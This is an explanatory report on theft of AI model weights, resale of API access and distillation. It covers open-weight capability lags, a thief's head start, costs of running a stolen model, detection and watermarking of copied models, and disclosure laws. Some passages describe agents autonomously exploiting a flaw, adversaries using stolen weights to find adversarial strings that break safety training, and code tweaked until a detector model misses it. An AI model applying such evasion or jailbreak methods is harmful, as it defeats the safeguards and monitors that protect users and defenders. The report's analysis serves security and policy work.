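The software around the model may explain a growing share of what attackers can do. Anthropic predicts in its *attack navigator* research that the software people use with a model will soon be a better sign of who is dangerous than the techniques they ask about. Hackaday (2026) reports that ARTEX already has rivals, including Cairn, CyberStrikeAI and pentestcode. According to an AWS summary, Amazon found that a China-linked attacker had given Cairn's agents a single instruction, to "obtain shell access" (control of a computer's command line), and that the agents discovered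 a previously unknown flaw on their own.

Unauthorised distillation may still help criminals indirectly. US agencies accuse DeepSeek of copying from American models, so someone who runs ARTEX on DeepSeek may be benefiting from the alleged copying. However, nobody has shown that the hacking ability came from it.

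## How much does a stolen model add to what anyone can download?

Most criminals seem to do well enough with models that anyone can rent or download, so the value of stealing a closed model depends on how far ahead it is of the best open-weight model at the time. Researchers usually express this gap as a lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model matching it.

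### The gap in months

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier, using an index that combines many tests. In October 2025 the average lag was around three months. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January, or 8 points on its index. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart, so the gap can look larger in points than in months.

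*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer figure. For each major open-weight model, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind on its release. Kimi's shorter lag matters more here, since a criminal can download the Chinese model as easily as the American one.

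Distillation probably helps keep the gap narrow. Published tests may also make the gap look narrower than it is, because developers can train their models to do well on them. Artificial Analysis, the firm whose scores Raschka used, rebuilt its main index in November to stop developers from training on most of it, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

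The gap is wider in hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Its July 2026 report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts them 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

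In the simulated attack, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the headline range of 4 to 7 months suggests. It fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best model of its time. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other skills, so the range can't be applied to biology, for example.

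Epoch AI put the lag in hacking at 6 to 7 months by October, using a different set of tests and a newer model, GLM-5.3. This doesn't establish that the lag had grown, because the two organisations' figures are close and their methods differ.

| Published | Measured by | Skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
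| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |

A model that is only a few months behind overall can be much weaker at a particular skill. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when its weights came out in July. That month AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested its hacking ability. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that it scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models. The tests described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included turning a known software flaw into a complete working attack. A thief who wanted help with that would have gained much more from a stolen American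 model than the general index implies.

### Calculating the head start

The time a thief gains is the lag minus the delay before the thief has the model running, with both counted from the model's release:

head start = lag − delay

Suppose the imaginary closed model Heron comes out on 1 January, and an open-weight model matches it 4 to 7 months later, between 1 May and 1 August. A thief who has Heron running on 1 March gets a lead of 2 to 5 months over people using open-weight models. If the stolen copy isn't working until 1 April, the lead falls to 1 to 4 months. The stolen copy's advantage may also shrink during that time, as open-weight models improve and the copy stays the same.

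Three things can make the head start longer.

| Case | When an open-weight model matches it | When the thief has it running | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft after an ordinary release | 4 to 7 months after release | 2 months after release | 2 to 5 months |
| Theft before release | 4 to 7 months after release | 3 months before release | 7 to 10 months |
| A model 7 months ahead of the trend | 11 to 14 months after release | 2 months after release | 9 to 12 months |
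| No new open-weight models | Never | At any time | Until the thief could get an equal model some other way |

#### Theft before release

Developers have working models internally before they sell them. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new method for attacking some of the mathematics behind two encryption standards. Anthropic found no practical threat to systems in use, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*. A spy who had copied those models would have had abilities that no customer could buy and no outsider had tested.

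Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said soon afterwards the company had postponed training its next leading model by at least six weeks to tighten security and safety. Delaying training protects against theft better than delaying release, because there is no finished model to steal while the company improves its defences.

#### Withheld skills

Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected organisations, was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind the old trend, they would need 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview. This calculation is only illustrative, because open-weight developers may make a similar jump, and AISI says the gap it measured can't predict whether they will. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, so in early December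 it was still too soon to test the 11-to-14-month estimate.

Restricting a model also makes it more attractive to steal, because criminals can't easily buy resold access and competitors can't collect its answers. After the July attack on Hugging Face, Epoch AI wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic allowed the level of hacking ability seen in the attack only through special access programmes, and that open-weight models did not yet have it.

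#### An end to free models

This comparison depends on companies continuing to publish the weights of strong models. Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited* reports that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to its most advanced models, while the Trump administration had debated barring American companies from using Chinese ones. An American ban would have little effect on criminals. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, the lag between downloadable models and the best closed ones would grow by a month every month unless other developers took their place.

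There are smaller signs of restraint. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, the analyst firm RedMonk found that developers were waiting longer to publish a model's weights after announcing it, and that Moonshot had tightened its licence terms. Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 to finish safety work. But developers were still publishing models at the end of 2026. Moonshot and Mistral published large ones in November, and Amazon published Ergo on 1 December.

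### What a thief still needs

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold all the weights in fast memory. Nvidia's H200, a common AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, and a standard server contains eight H200s, for a total of about 1.1 terabytes. One server can therefore hold a model with a trillion weights, but at 8 bits each the weights take up a full terabyte, which leaves little room for the text the model is working on.

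The rents below are calculated at $3 per chip per hour, or about $17,000 per server for a 30-day month, though real prices vary considerably. The size of Kimi K3 comes from Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*.

| Model | Memory for the weights | Servers | Rent per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion weights at 4 bits | 0.5 terabytes | 1 | $17,000 |
| 1 trillion weights at 8 bits | 1 terabyte | 1, with little to spare | $17,000 |
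| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion weights) at 4 bits | 1.4 terabytes | 2 | $35,000 |
| A closed model with a 4-terabyte file | 4 terabytes | 4 | $69,000 |

A server without AI chips can run a large model more cheaply but much more slowly. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. If a model uses 50 billion weights per token, stored at 4 bits each, the server has to read 25 gigabytes per token. It might read 400 gigabytes a second from its ordinary memory, so it could write at most 16 tokens a second.

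That is fast enough to answer questions but much too slow for automated hacking. A machine reading 100 tokens a second would need 162 days to process the 1.4 billion input tokens that ARTEX used in one intrusion. Even if it could reuse nine-tenths of the text from earlier requests, it would need 16 days.

Besides hardware, the thief needs the model's architecture and its tokenizer, the component that converts text into the numbers the model processes. Developers write their software for particular chips, so a model that ran on Google's own chips would need new software to run on Nvidia's. The thief has to get all this working without the developer's help, whereas the publisher of an open-weight model normally supplies the necessary files and instructions.

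A small criminal group could perhaps afford one server, but it would probably lack the engineers to run it, and a stolen account would be far cheaper. If the group rented servers rather than breaking into someone else's, it would also leave payment records and give the hosting company a chance to notice.

A large criminal organisation could easily afford the hardware. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis estimated that the ransomware group Conti extorted at least $180 million in 2021. Four servers at the assumed rent would cost about $830,000 a year, less than half a percent of Conti's takings. Such a group could also hire engineers, but the theft would be worthwhile only if the group expected a few months' lead to bring in enough extra income.

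A state can run many copies of a stolen model in its own data centres, have specialists work on the missing software, and keep the operation secret. If it is short of chips, as China is because of American export controls, stolen weights would let it use the chips it has to run a model rather than train one.

### Why a state might want weights it doesn't need to run

A state with strong AI companies gains less from using a stolen model than a comparison with open-weight models suggests, because it may have access to unpublished domestic models. Its developers could still use the weights for research by continuing to train the stolen model, examining how it works internally, or using its full output probabilities to train their own models. These benefits could continue after other models overtake the stolen one.

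The weights would also help a foreign intelligence service study an opponent's systems. If an American agency used Heron to look for malicious code, a service with a copy could keep changing its own code until Heron missed it. It could try millions of versions without sending any requests to the developer, so no monitoring system would flag the attempts.

Experiments suggest that having a model's weights helps an attacker manipulate it. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used the weights of open models to find strings of text that made those models ignore their safety training. Some of the strings also worked on closed models, including ChatGPT. An attacker with the target's own weights wouldn't have to rely on strings carrying over from a different model. This advantage lasts as long as the target model is in use,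 even after a better one is free to download.

### Two historical comparisons

#### The NSA's hacking tools

On 14 April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a collection of hacking tools that researchers attributed to the NSA. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows. On 12 May the WannaCry worm used EternalBlue to spread around the world, locking computers and demanding payment. The National Audit Office's *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017) found that it disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 health service trusts. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

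The case shows that once an advanced state's tools are public, others can quickly use them and nobody can recall them. In 2019, the security company Symantec found that a group linked to China had been using versions of some of the tools since March 2016, more than a year before they were published. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them after observing an NSA attack. A state can therefore benefit from another's tools for a long time without the public knowing.

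The comparison fails in several ways. EternalBlue was a small program that ran on an ordinary computer, while a frontier model needs expensive servers. The Shadow Brokers gave their collection to everyone, which a state that had stolen weights would be unlikely to do. EternalBlue also had no free alternative that was nearly as good. A stolen model would be worse in one respect, because Microsoft could fix the flaw that EternalBlue used, whereas a model can be used to look for new flaws after defenders fix the old ones.

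#### Soviet atomic espionage

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the American attacks on Japan. The bomb closely followed the American plutonium design, which the physicist Klaus Fuchs and others had passed to Soviet intelligence. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. A shortage of uranium was a major constraint that stolen documents could not remove.

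Soviet atomic espionage is a good comparison for a rival state that already has capable scientists. It saved Soviet physicists time and some mistakes, but they still needed factories and materials. They copied the American design first because they knew it worked, even though they had ideas for a better bomb, and they tested a lighter, more powerful one in 1951. A state might likewise use stolen weights to check its own developers' approach.

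The comparison with Soviet atomic espionage fits stolen algorithmic insights better than stolen weights, because the Soviet Union still had to build the bomb. A bomb design from 1945 was still dangerous in 1949, while a model from four years ago is now obsolete. The Soviet Union also had no legal alternative like today's downloadable models, which are only a few months behind the best.

### Do a few months matter?

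Some people think open release has made it much less important to keep frontier models away from criminals. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls the effort "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on securing computer systems. He cites a careless hacker in Ethiopia who broke into at least 14 companies with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Uren thinks the hacker could have done the same with a free model on his own machine.

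Epoch AI provided stronger evidence in October 2026, when it reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. The model did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Attackers can therefore use AI dangerously without a stolen model.

Governments also expect these abilities to spread. CyberScoop reported that in June the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned of fundamental changes within "months". According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, American agencies said on 2 December that they expected cybercriminals and US adversaries to get the capabilities of the newest models.

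Supporters of open models add that defenders need them too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July attack after American models refused to help. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who argues that a system that stops one attack can help fend off millions more.

In the same article, Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a ransomware group can change its methods in a week, while a hospital can't. On this view, a lead of a few months matters a great deal because it lets defenders find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good model. AISI similarly describes the gap as time to prepare, and defenders lose that time if the weights are stolen early.

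The results for hacking support this second view. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Uren mainly criticises refusals and limits on who may use a model, but protecting the weights can still be worthwhile even though people get around these limits. His prediction of a Mythos-class model on every desk may also take a while to come true, since RedMonk considers even Kimi K3 impractical to run locally.

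Uren is probably right about ordinary crime, because free models are already good enough for it. The case for guarding the weights is much stronger when the thief is a state and the model is unreleased or restricted, because the thief then gets the longest head start and can make full use of it. The value of the extra months to everyone else depends on how defenders use them. Microsoft published its fix for the EternalBlue flaw 59 days before WannaCry, but many organisations had not installed it by then.

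## Why is the spread so hard to measure?

Nobody can say how many thieves or buyers have already gained a head start from stolen weights or resold accounts, because some of the available counts miss most incidents and others include incidents that never happened.

### What the counts leave out

A company whose weights are stolen still has its own copy, so it may not notice the theft for years, and counts of theft lag behind events. If half of all thefts took three years to surface, the count for 2026 would be too low until about 2029. A chart of thefts by year could show a recent decline even if thefts were becoming more common.

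Victims have reasons to stay silent, as the lack of public replies to Khanna's letters suggests. Spies do too, because once a breach becomes public, the company can fix the vulnerability they used and look for others.

An invented example shows how little an empty record proves. Suppose each theft of a frontier model's weights has a 20% chance of becoming public, and that each comes to light or stays hidden independently of the others. The chance that three thefts all stay hidden is then:

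0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or 51%

The absence of reported thefts is weak evidence that none happened. Someone who began by thinking "no thefts" and "three thefts" equally likely should, after hearing of none, put about 66% on no thefts and 34% on three. But the thefts may not be independent. If one careful intelligence service carried out all three, they might surface together or not at all, and the chance of hearing about none of them would be closer to 80%.

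Providers count only the abuse they detect, so better detection can look like more abuse. If a provider finds 30% of 10,000 fraudulent accounts one year and 50% of 8,000 the next, its reported count rises from 3,000 to 4,000 even though the actual number fell. Anthropic's counts of accounts and exchanges have this weakness, and they may also include some customers it mistook for copiers.

### What the counts get wrong

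Counts of listings are a poor guide to sales. One vendor posted 11 of the 25 listings in the Malla study, so counting listings would have exaggerated the number of sellers. A listing may also offer a product that doesn't exist. But a seller who deals only with trusted customers never appears in the count, and a single listing may attract thousands of buyers or none.

Proxies distort figures about who uses a model and where. Qian notes that Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026. Singapore is rich and has many programmers, but some of the traffic attributed to it comes from elsewhere. Qian herself uses Claude from mainland China through a connection in Singapore. Usage figures by country therefore overstate Singapore's use and understate China's by an unknown amount.

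It is equally hard to tell how many people use an account. According to The Next Web, the American agencies described single accounts used from many internet addresses, and intermediaries that remove identifying data from requests. A busy account could belong to one company collecting training data or to a hundred programmers sharing a transfer station. A provider that guesses wrong will count ordinary resale as distillation, or distillation as resale.

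Most of the numbers also come from security firms, governments and AI companies with a stake in them, and their biases don't cancel out. AI companies have reasons to publicise distillation by foreign competitors and to keep quiet about break-ins to their own systems, which can make distillation look more common relative to weight theft than it is.

People also introduce errors when they repeat findings. The CISPA audit covered three resellers, for example, but was later described as covering 17. Repetition can also make one company's logs look like several independent sources.

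### Estimating the sellers nobody found

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a pond by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing what share of a later catch is marked. Researchers could apply the same method to sellers of AI access.

Suppose a spring survey finds 40 sellers and an autumn survey finds 50, with 10 in both. These numbers are invented. Of the 50 sellers in the autumn survey, the spring survey had already found 10, or 20%. If the spring survey found 20% of all sellers, its 40 sellers imply a total of about 200:

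(40 × 50) ÷ 10 = 200

The surveys found only 80 different sellers between them, so about 120 would have appeared in neither. The estimate is rough even under ideal conditions, because chance could easily have produced an overlap of 7 or 13, which would give totals of about 286 and 154.

The method assumes that every seller is equally likely to appear in a survey, which is unlikely in a grey market. Suppose there are 1,000 sellers, of whom 200 advertise openly and 800 deal only with people they know. Surveys of public forums can reach only the 200. Two surveys could again find 40 and 50 sellers, with 10 appearing in both, and the formula would again give 200, a fifth of the true total.

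The estimate gets worse if both surveys favour the best-known of the open sellers. With 25 sellers in common instead of 10, the formula gives 80. Researchers who have found the same conspicuous sellers twice may take the large overlap as a sign that they have found nearly everyone.

Other errors push the estimate up. A seller who uses a different name in each survey looks like two people, which reduces the overlap between the surveys. Turnover also reduces it, because sellers who close in the summer can't appear in the autumn survey. Researchers can correct for some of this by matching payment addresses and website records, but no formula can recover sellers whom neither survey could have found.

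### How to prove that a model was copied

Investigators could avoid some of these problems by examining the models themselves. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) requires a model's fingerprint to survive changes to the model and to be absent from models trained independently. Otherwise, investigators would miss stolen models that had been modified, or accuse developers who had stolen nothing.

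| Method | What the tester needs | What a match suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | Both models' weights, or samples of them | The two files share an origin |
| Comparing answers | Access to both models, and to unrelated ones for comparison | One model was probably adapted from the other |
| Looking for a teacher's influence | Usually the student's weights or token probabilities, and a list of possible teachers | The student probably trained on the teacher's text |
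| Checking for a watermark | The secret key, and a mark added before the copying | Marked text got into the training data |
| Asking the model what it is | A chat window | Very little |

#### Comparing weights

Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with weights that don't line up. A model adapted from another keeps much of the original's weight pattern. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) uses this difference in a statistical test of whether two models have separate origins. The test can't distinguish between one model descending from the other and both descending from a third, which is a serious limitation when so many developers start from the same open models.

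*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that identifies a model's parent by sampling 100 to 300 megabytes of the model's file instead of downloading all of it, which might be 15 gigabytes. In a test on 15 public models with documented origins, against eight possible parents, the tool identified the correct parent in all 13 cases where there was one. It also raised no false alarms in 107 difficult comparisons where the correct answer was no.

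The sample is so small that, even with these perfect scores, the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 3% and the true detection rate only about 80%. The tool also gives no verdict when the evidence is unclear, which reduces its errors but leaves some disputes unresolved. Still, more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent, so there are many models for such a tool to examine.

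When a suspect model is available only through an API, investigators can compare its answers with those of the alleged parent. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that sends varied prompts to the suspect model and checks whether it agrees with the alleged parent more often than unrelated models do. The comparison with unrelated models is essential because nearly every model will complete "the capital of France is" in the same way.

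*TokenPrint* (2026) uses 250 factual questions to compare the words to which models assign high probability at a late stage of processing. The similarities matched known family relationships, even between models from different organisations, but the paper warns that such evidence can't reliably establish a model's exact origin.

#### Finding a teacher

Comparing weights doesn't reveal distillation, because a student model trained on a teacher model's text can have unrelated weights. Investigators have to look for the teacher's influence in the student's outputs or in the probabilities it assigns to text.

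Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained one set of small models on a teacher model's reasoning and another only on correct answers. They then measured how well a suspect model predicted the teacher's reasoning and compared its score with those of both sets. The test flagged every distilled suspect at a significance level of 0.02, so it should wrongly flag about 2% of models that weren't distilled.

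When few models are copies, even a two percent false positive rate can make a large share of accusations wrong. If five of 100 tested models are copies, the test would flag all five and about two of the other 95, so about two of the seven accusations would be wrong. The experiment was also preliminary. It used one teacher model with 7 billion weights and suspect models with 3 billion, while real developers mix data from many sources.

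*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) found it "quite difficult" in general to tell whether a model had any particular teacher. Its method works better when the investigator has an earlier version of the same model. It measures whether the later version's answers have shifted towards those of one candidate teacher, which should remove the influence of any text that both versions were trained on. The study applied the method to Alibaba's QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, and treats the results as evidence of potential distillation, not proof.

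Other researchers have tried to work with less access. The method in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) needs the student's weights but not the teacher's weights or the training data. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, used only the students' text. They found that shared phrases were an unreliable clue and that grammatical patterns, such as frequently putting two adjectives before a noun, were more informative. Their method chooses from a fixed list of teachers, so it could pick the wrong one if the real teacher isn't on the list.

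#### Watermarks that a student inherits

A developer can make the job easier by watermarking its model's text in advance. A model often has several equally good choices for the next word, and the software normally picks one at random. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding words determine the pick. Readers see nothing unusual, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match the ones the key would produce.

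Some watermarks also pass to a student model trained on the marked text, which provides evidence of the copying. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that students trained on watermarked reasoning favoured the words picked out by the watermark's key. An effect this strong should arise by chance in fewer than one in 100 students trained on unmarked text. The students trained on watermarked reasoning still improved at school mathematics about as much as those trained on unmarked text.

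Stronger marks can make the teacher's answers worse. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, reduced this harm by using a stand-in for the student to predict which word choices the student would absorb. Their method worked for mathematics, conversation and code, even when they didn't know the student's design. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, put their mark in rewritten reasoning traces and report "essentially no false alarms". That approach requires a developer to show customers some version of the traces, and many American companies hide them.

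*Radioactive Feedback* (2026) shows that a mark can pass from a teacher model to a student through numerical scores alone. The student never saw the teacher's text, but training on scores for its own answers gave it a detectable preference for certain forms of answer and ways of solving problems. This could help expose developers who use a rival's model as a grader. The mark remained detectable after further training, although deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it.

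Companies have begun to watermark text on a large scale, though for a different purpose. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced a watermark for future Claude models to comply with the EU AI Act. The watermark also covers text sent through the API and Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Anthropic gives no evidence on whether a student model would inherit the watermark.

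The watermark is hard to embed in short texts, factual statements and code, where few alternative wordings are equally good. This seriously limits its use for detecting distillation, because programming was a main target of the campaigns Anthropic described. A copier can also remove the watermark by having another model rewrite all the text. Its absence therefore doesn't prove that a suspected copier is innocent.

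#### When a model gives the wrong name

In December 2024, users noticed that DeepSeek's V3 often claimed to be ChatGPT. This doesn't prove copying, as many assumed, because a model can learn to give the wrong name from ordinary web pages. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) suggests that references to popular services in general training data can cause some cases of models giving the wrong name, naming the wrong creator or linking to another company's services.

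DeepSeek offered a similar explanation in the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. The company said that some web pages in the training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and that it had not deliberately included OpenAI's output in that phase of training. Outsiders can't check this, but the explanation is plausible. It also proves little if a model gives its own name correctly. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) points out that a developer can easily change the name a model gives with an instruction or a little extra training.

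Text on the open web can mislead the more sophisticated tests too. Chen and Du's non-copying models were trained only on reference answers, but a real developer's model has probably been trained on plenty of ChatGPT and Claude output from the web. The test's false positive rate might therefore exceed 2% outside the laboratory. Two developers who used the same public collection of Claude's answers could also look like copiers, even if neither had ever opened an account.

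Watermarks will not solve this problem if every customer's text carries the same mark. Marked blog posts and translations will end up on the web, and later models will train on them. Detecting the mark in a model's output would then show that Claude's text had reached the training data, but not how. Using a separate key for suspicious accounts would give better evidence, although a customer of a transfer station might still publish the marked text.

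### What developers must disclose about stolen weights

Disclosure laws could fill some of the gaps in the record. California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced models, and the European Union has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, but the three treat a stolen model very differently.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
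| When must a developer report a weight theft? | When it causes death or bodily injury | When it causes death or bodily injury | When it is a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after establishing the incident or having reason to believe in it | 5 days after becoming aware of the model's involvement |
| Who receives the report? | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
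| What will the public see? | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 | An anonymised annual summary from 2028 | No publication of incident reports required |

#### California and New York

A clause in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report unauthorised access to weights, or their removal, only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied an imaginary model called Heron and used it quietly for research, Heron's maker would have nothing to report under this clause. The same would be true if a gang used Heron to steal $200 million from banks without hurting anyone.

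Another clause covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which includes more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. But the clause applies only if the model did something specific, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. If a gang directed the model closely, the clause might not cover even enormous losses.

SB 53's whistleblower section uses a broader definition that also counts a theft that damages property. That definition helps determine which employees the section protects, but it doesn't expand what the company has to report. A fall in the company's share price doesn't count as property damage anywhere in the law.

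The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later training. It only encourages reports for smaller models. Stealing a half-trained copy before it passed the threshold might also fall outside the definition, though a court could read it differently. A developer that fails to report a covered incident risks a penalty of up to $1 million.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same injury condition as California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its shorter deadline will make reports faster, but it won't require reports of thefts that California's law leaves out.

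The New York State Senate's earlier version was much broader. It covered theft, accidental release and unauthorised access to weights if there was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. The governor signed that version in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and the amendment replaced it. California also narrowed its bill deliberately. An analysis published by the California Legislature lists a change limiting some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm".

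Narrow definitions spare officials many minor reports and leave fewer sensitive files for attackers to steal. But officials may then learn about a theft only after someone has used the model to hurt people, and only if the developer discovers the connection. Both states also exempt the individual reports from public-records requests, so researchers will have to rely on the annual summaries.

#### The EU code

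The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires a company to report the loss of weights even if it has caused no injury. It defines exfiltration as access to or transfer of "weights or associated assets" from secure storage by the model itself or an unauthorised actor. A company must report once it has a reasonable suspicion, without waiting to finish its investigation. On this reading, the maker of Heron would have to report the spy's theft within five days of noticing it.

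A theft could still go unreported. An engineer who is allowed to open the weights and copies them for a competitor may not count as an "unauthorised actor". A file leaked from a customer's computer, as in Mistral's case, may not have been in the developer's "secure storage". "Associated assets" could include the architecture or source code, but the definition doesn't specify this.

A more basic difficulty is that the code gives priority to the definitions in the AI Act, which defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. A company that wanted to stay silent might argue that a quiet theft had caused none of these. I find that argument weak, because the code explicitly lists the loss of weights among the events to report.

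The code binds only companies that sign it, and Meta declined to do so in 2025. Companies that don't sign must still report serious incidents under the AI Act, where the definition of "serious incident" matters even more. Failed attempts also remain largely invisible, because the code calls for data on near misses only when they form a pattern that seems connected to a serious incident.

None of the three requires a report just because a competitor has distilled a model or a reseller has sold access to it. A company also can't report a theft it never notices.

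### Which data would help most?

Measuring the share of abuse that providers detect would improve the estimates more than another large count of banned accounts. A provider could do this by having outsiders open disguised accounts and resell access without telling its security team. If the team caught 60 of 200 planted accounts, its detection rate would be about 30%, which would suggest that it misses about seven abusive accounts for every three it finds. The planted accounts would have to resemble real abusive accounts, or the test would overstate the detection rate.

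For stolen weights, the most useful addition would be a confidential register of thefts and serious attempts, including those that harmed no one. It should record when each intrusion happened and when it was discovered. Epidemiologists used the long delay between HIV infection and AIDS to estimate how many people were already infected. Investigators could similarly use the delay between theft and discovery to estimate the number of undiscovered thefts, although a handful of cases would give only a rough estimate.

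To measure resale, researchers need to make repeated test purchases and share a list of sellers' payment addresses, so that they can recognise the same seller under different names. Payment records would show how much the sellers actually sold.

To settle a distillation dispute, a neutral examiner would need the accused company's training data and earlier versions of its model. The company has little reason to hand these over, but its accusers could publish better numbers without its help. Anthropic, for instance, could say how many tokens were in the 16 million exchanges it reported.

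## What can companies and governments do about resale and copying?

Resellers and copiers are formally customers, so measures against them also affect customers who have done nothing wrong, whereas guarding a file of weights rarely does. Providers have relied mostly on blocks, identity checks and bans. By December 2026, the American government had made detailed accusations but produced little law.

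### Regional blocks and ownership rules

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, for what it calls national security reasons, but a Chinese company could still open an account through a subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic closed this gap in September 2025 with its rule on majority ownership, which applies wherever a business operates. An executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. If so, it turned away many customers who had been open about their ownership.

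The rule was much less effective against customers who lied. In February 2026 Anthropic described "hydra clusters", networks of fraudulent accounts spread across its own API and other companies' cloud platforms. One network had more than 20,000 accounts.

Access restrictions also hurt Chinese-owned businesses abroad, even those that only want help with bookkeeping. Programmers in China who want to use Claude have to send their work through a reseller who can read it.

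### Identity checks

Checking a photo ID and a live selfie ties an account to a person, so the provider can refuse to serve that person again. Qian calls Claude the first major consumer AI platform to check identity this thoroughly. Anthropic checks only some users, when a particular use or a warning sign prompts it.

The checks seem to have had little early effect. Qian found transfer stations still selling Claude at a tenth of the official price in May 2026, the month after the checks began, whereas a shortage of accounts would have been expected to push prices up. Anthropic also says the campaign it attributes to Alibaba, which used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts, began in late April.

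A rough calculation suggests that face checks on every account would drive out people who collect small free credits but leave larger operators in business. Suppose recruiting someone to pass a check costs $30, about what traders charged for a Worldcoin identity, and usage resells at a tenth of list price. An account opened for its $5 of free credit brings in 50 cents, so the check would make it unprofitable. A $200 subscription that yields $3,000 worth of usage brings in $300, enough to cover the subscription and the recruit. If the provider checks only a few accounts, merchants can abandon those and keep the rest.

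Honest users have to hand over identity documents that someone may later steal. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside supplier might have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users.

### Bans and limits on use

Banning an account stops its traffic but leaves its supplier in business. According to The Edge Singapore, OpenAI told the House China committee that DeepSeek's copying continued and evolved despite OpenAI's countermeasures.

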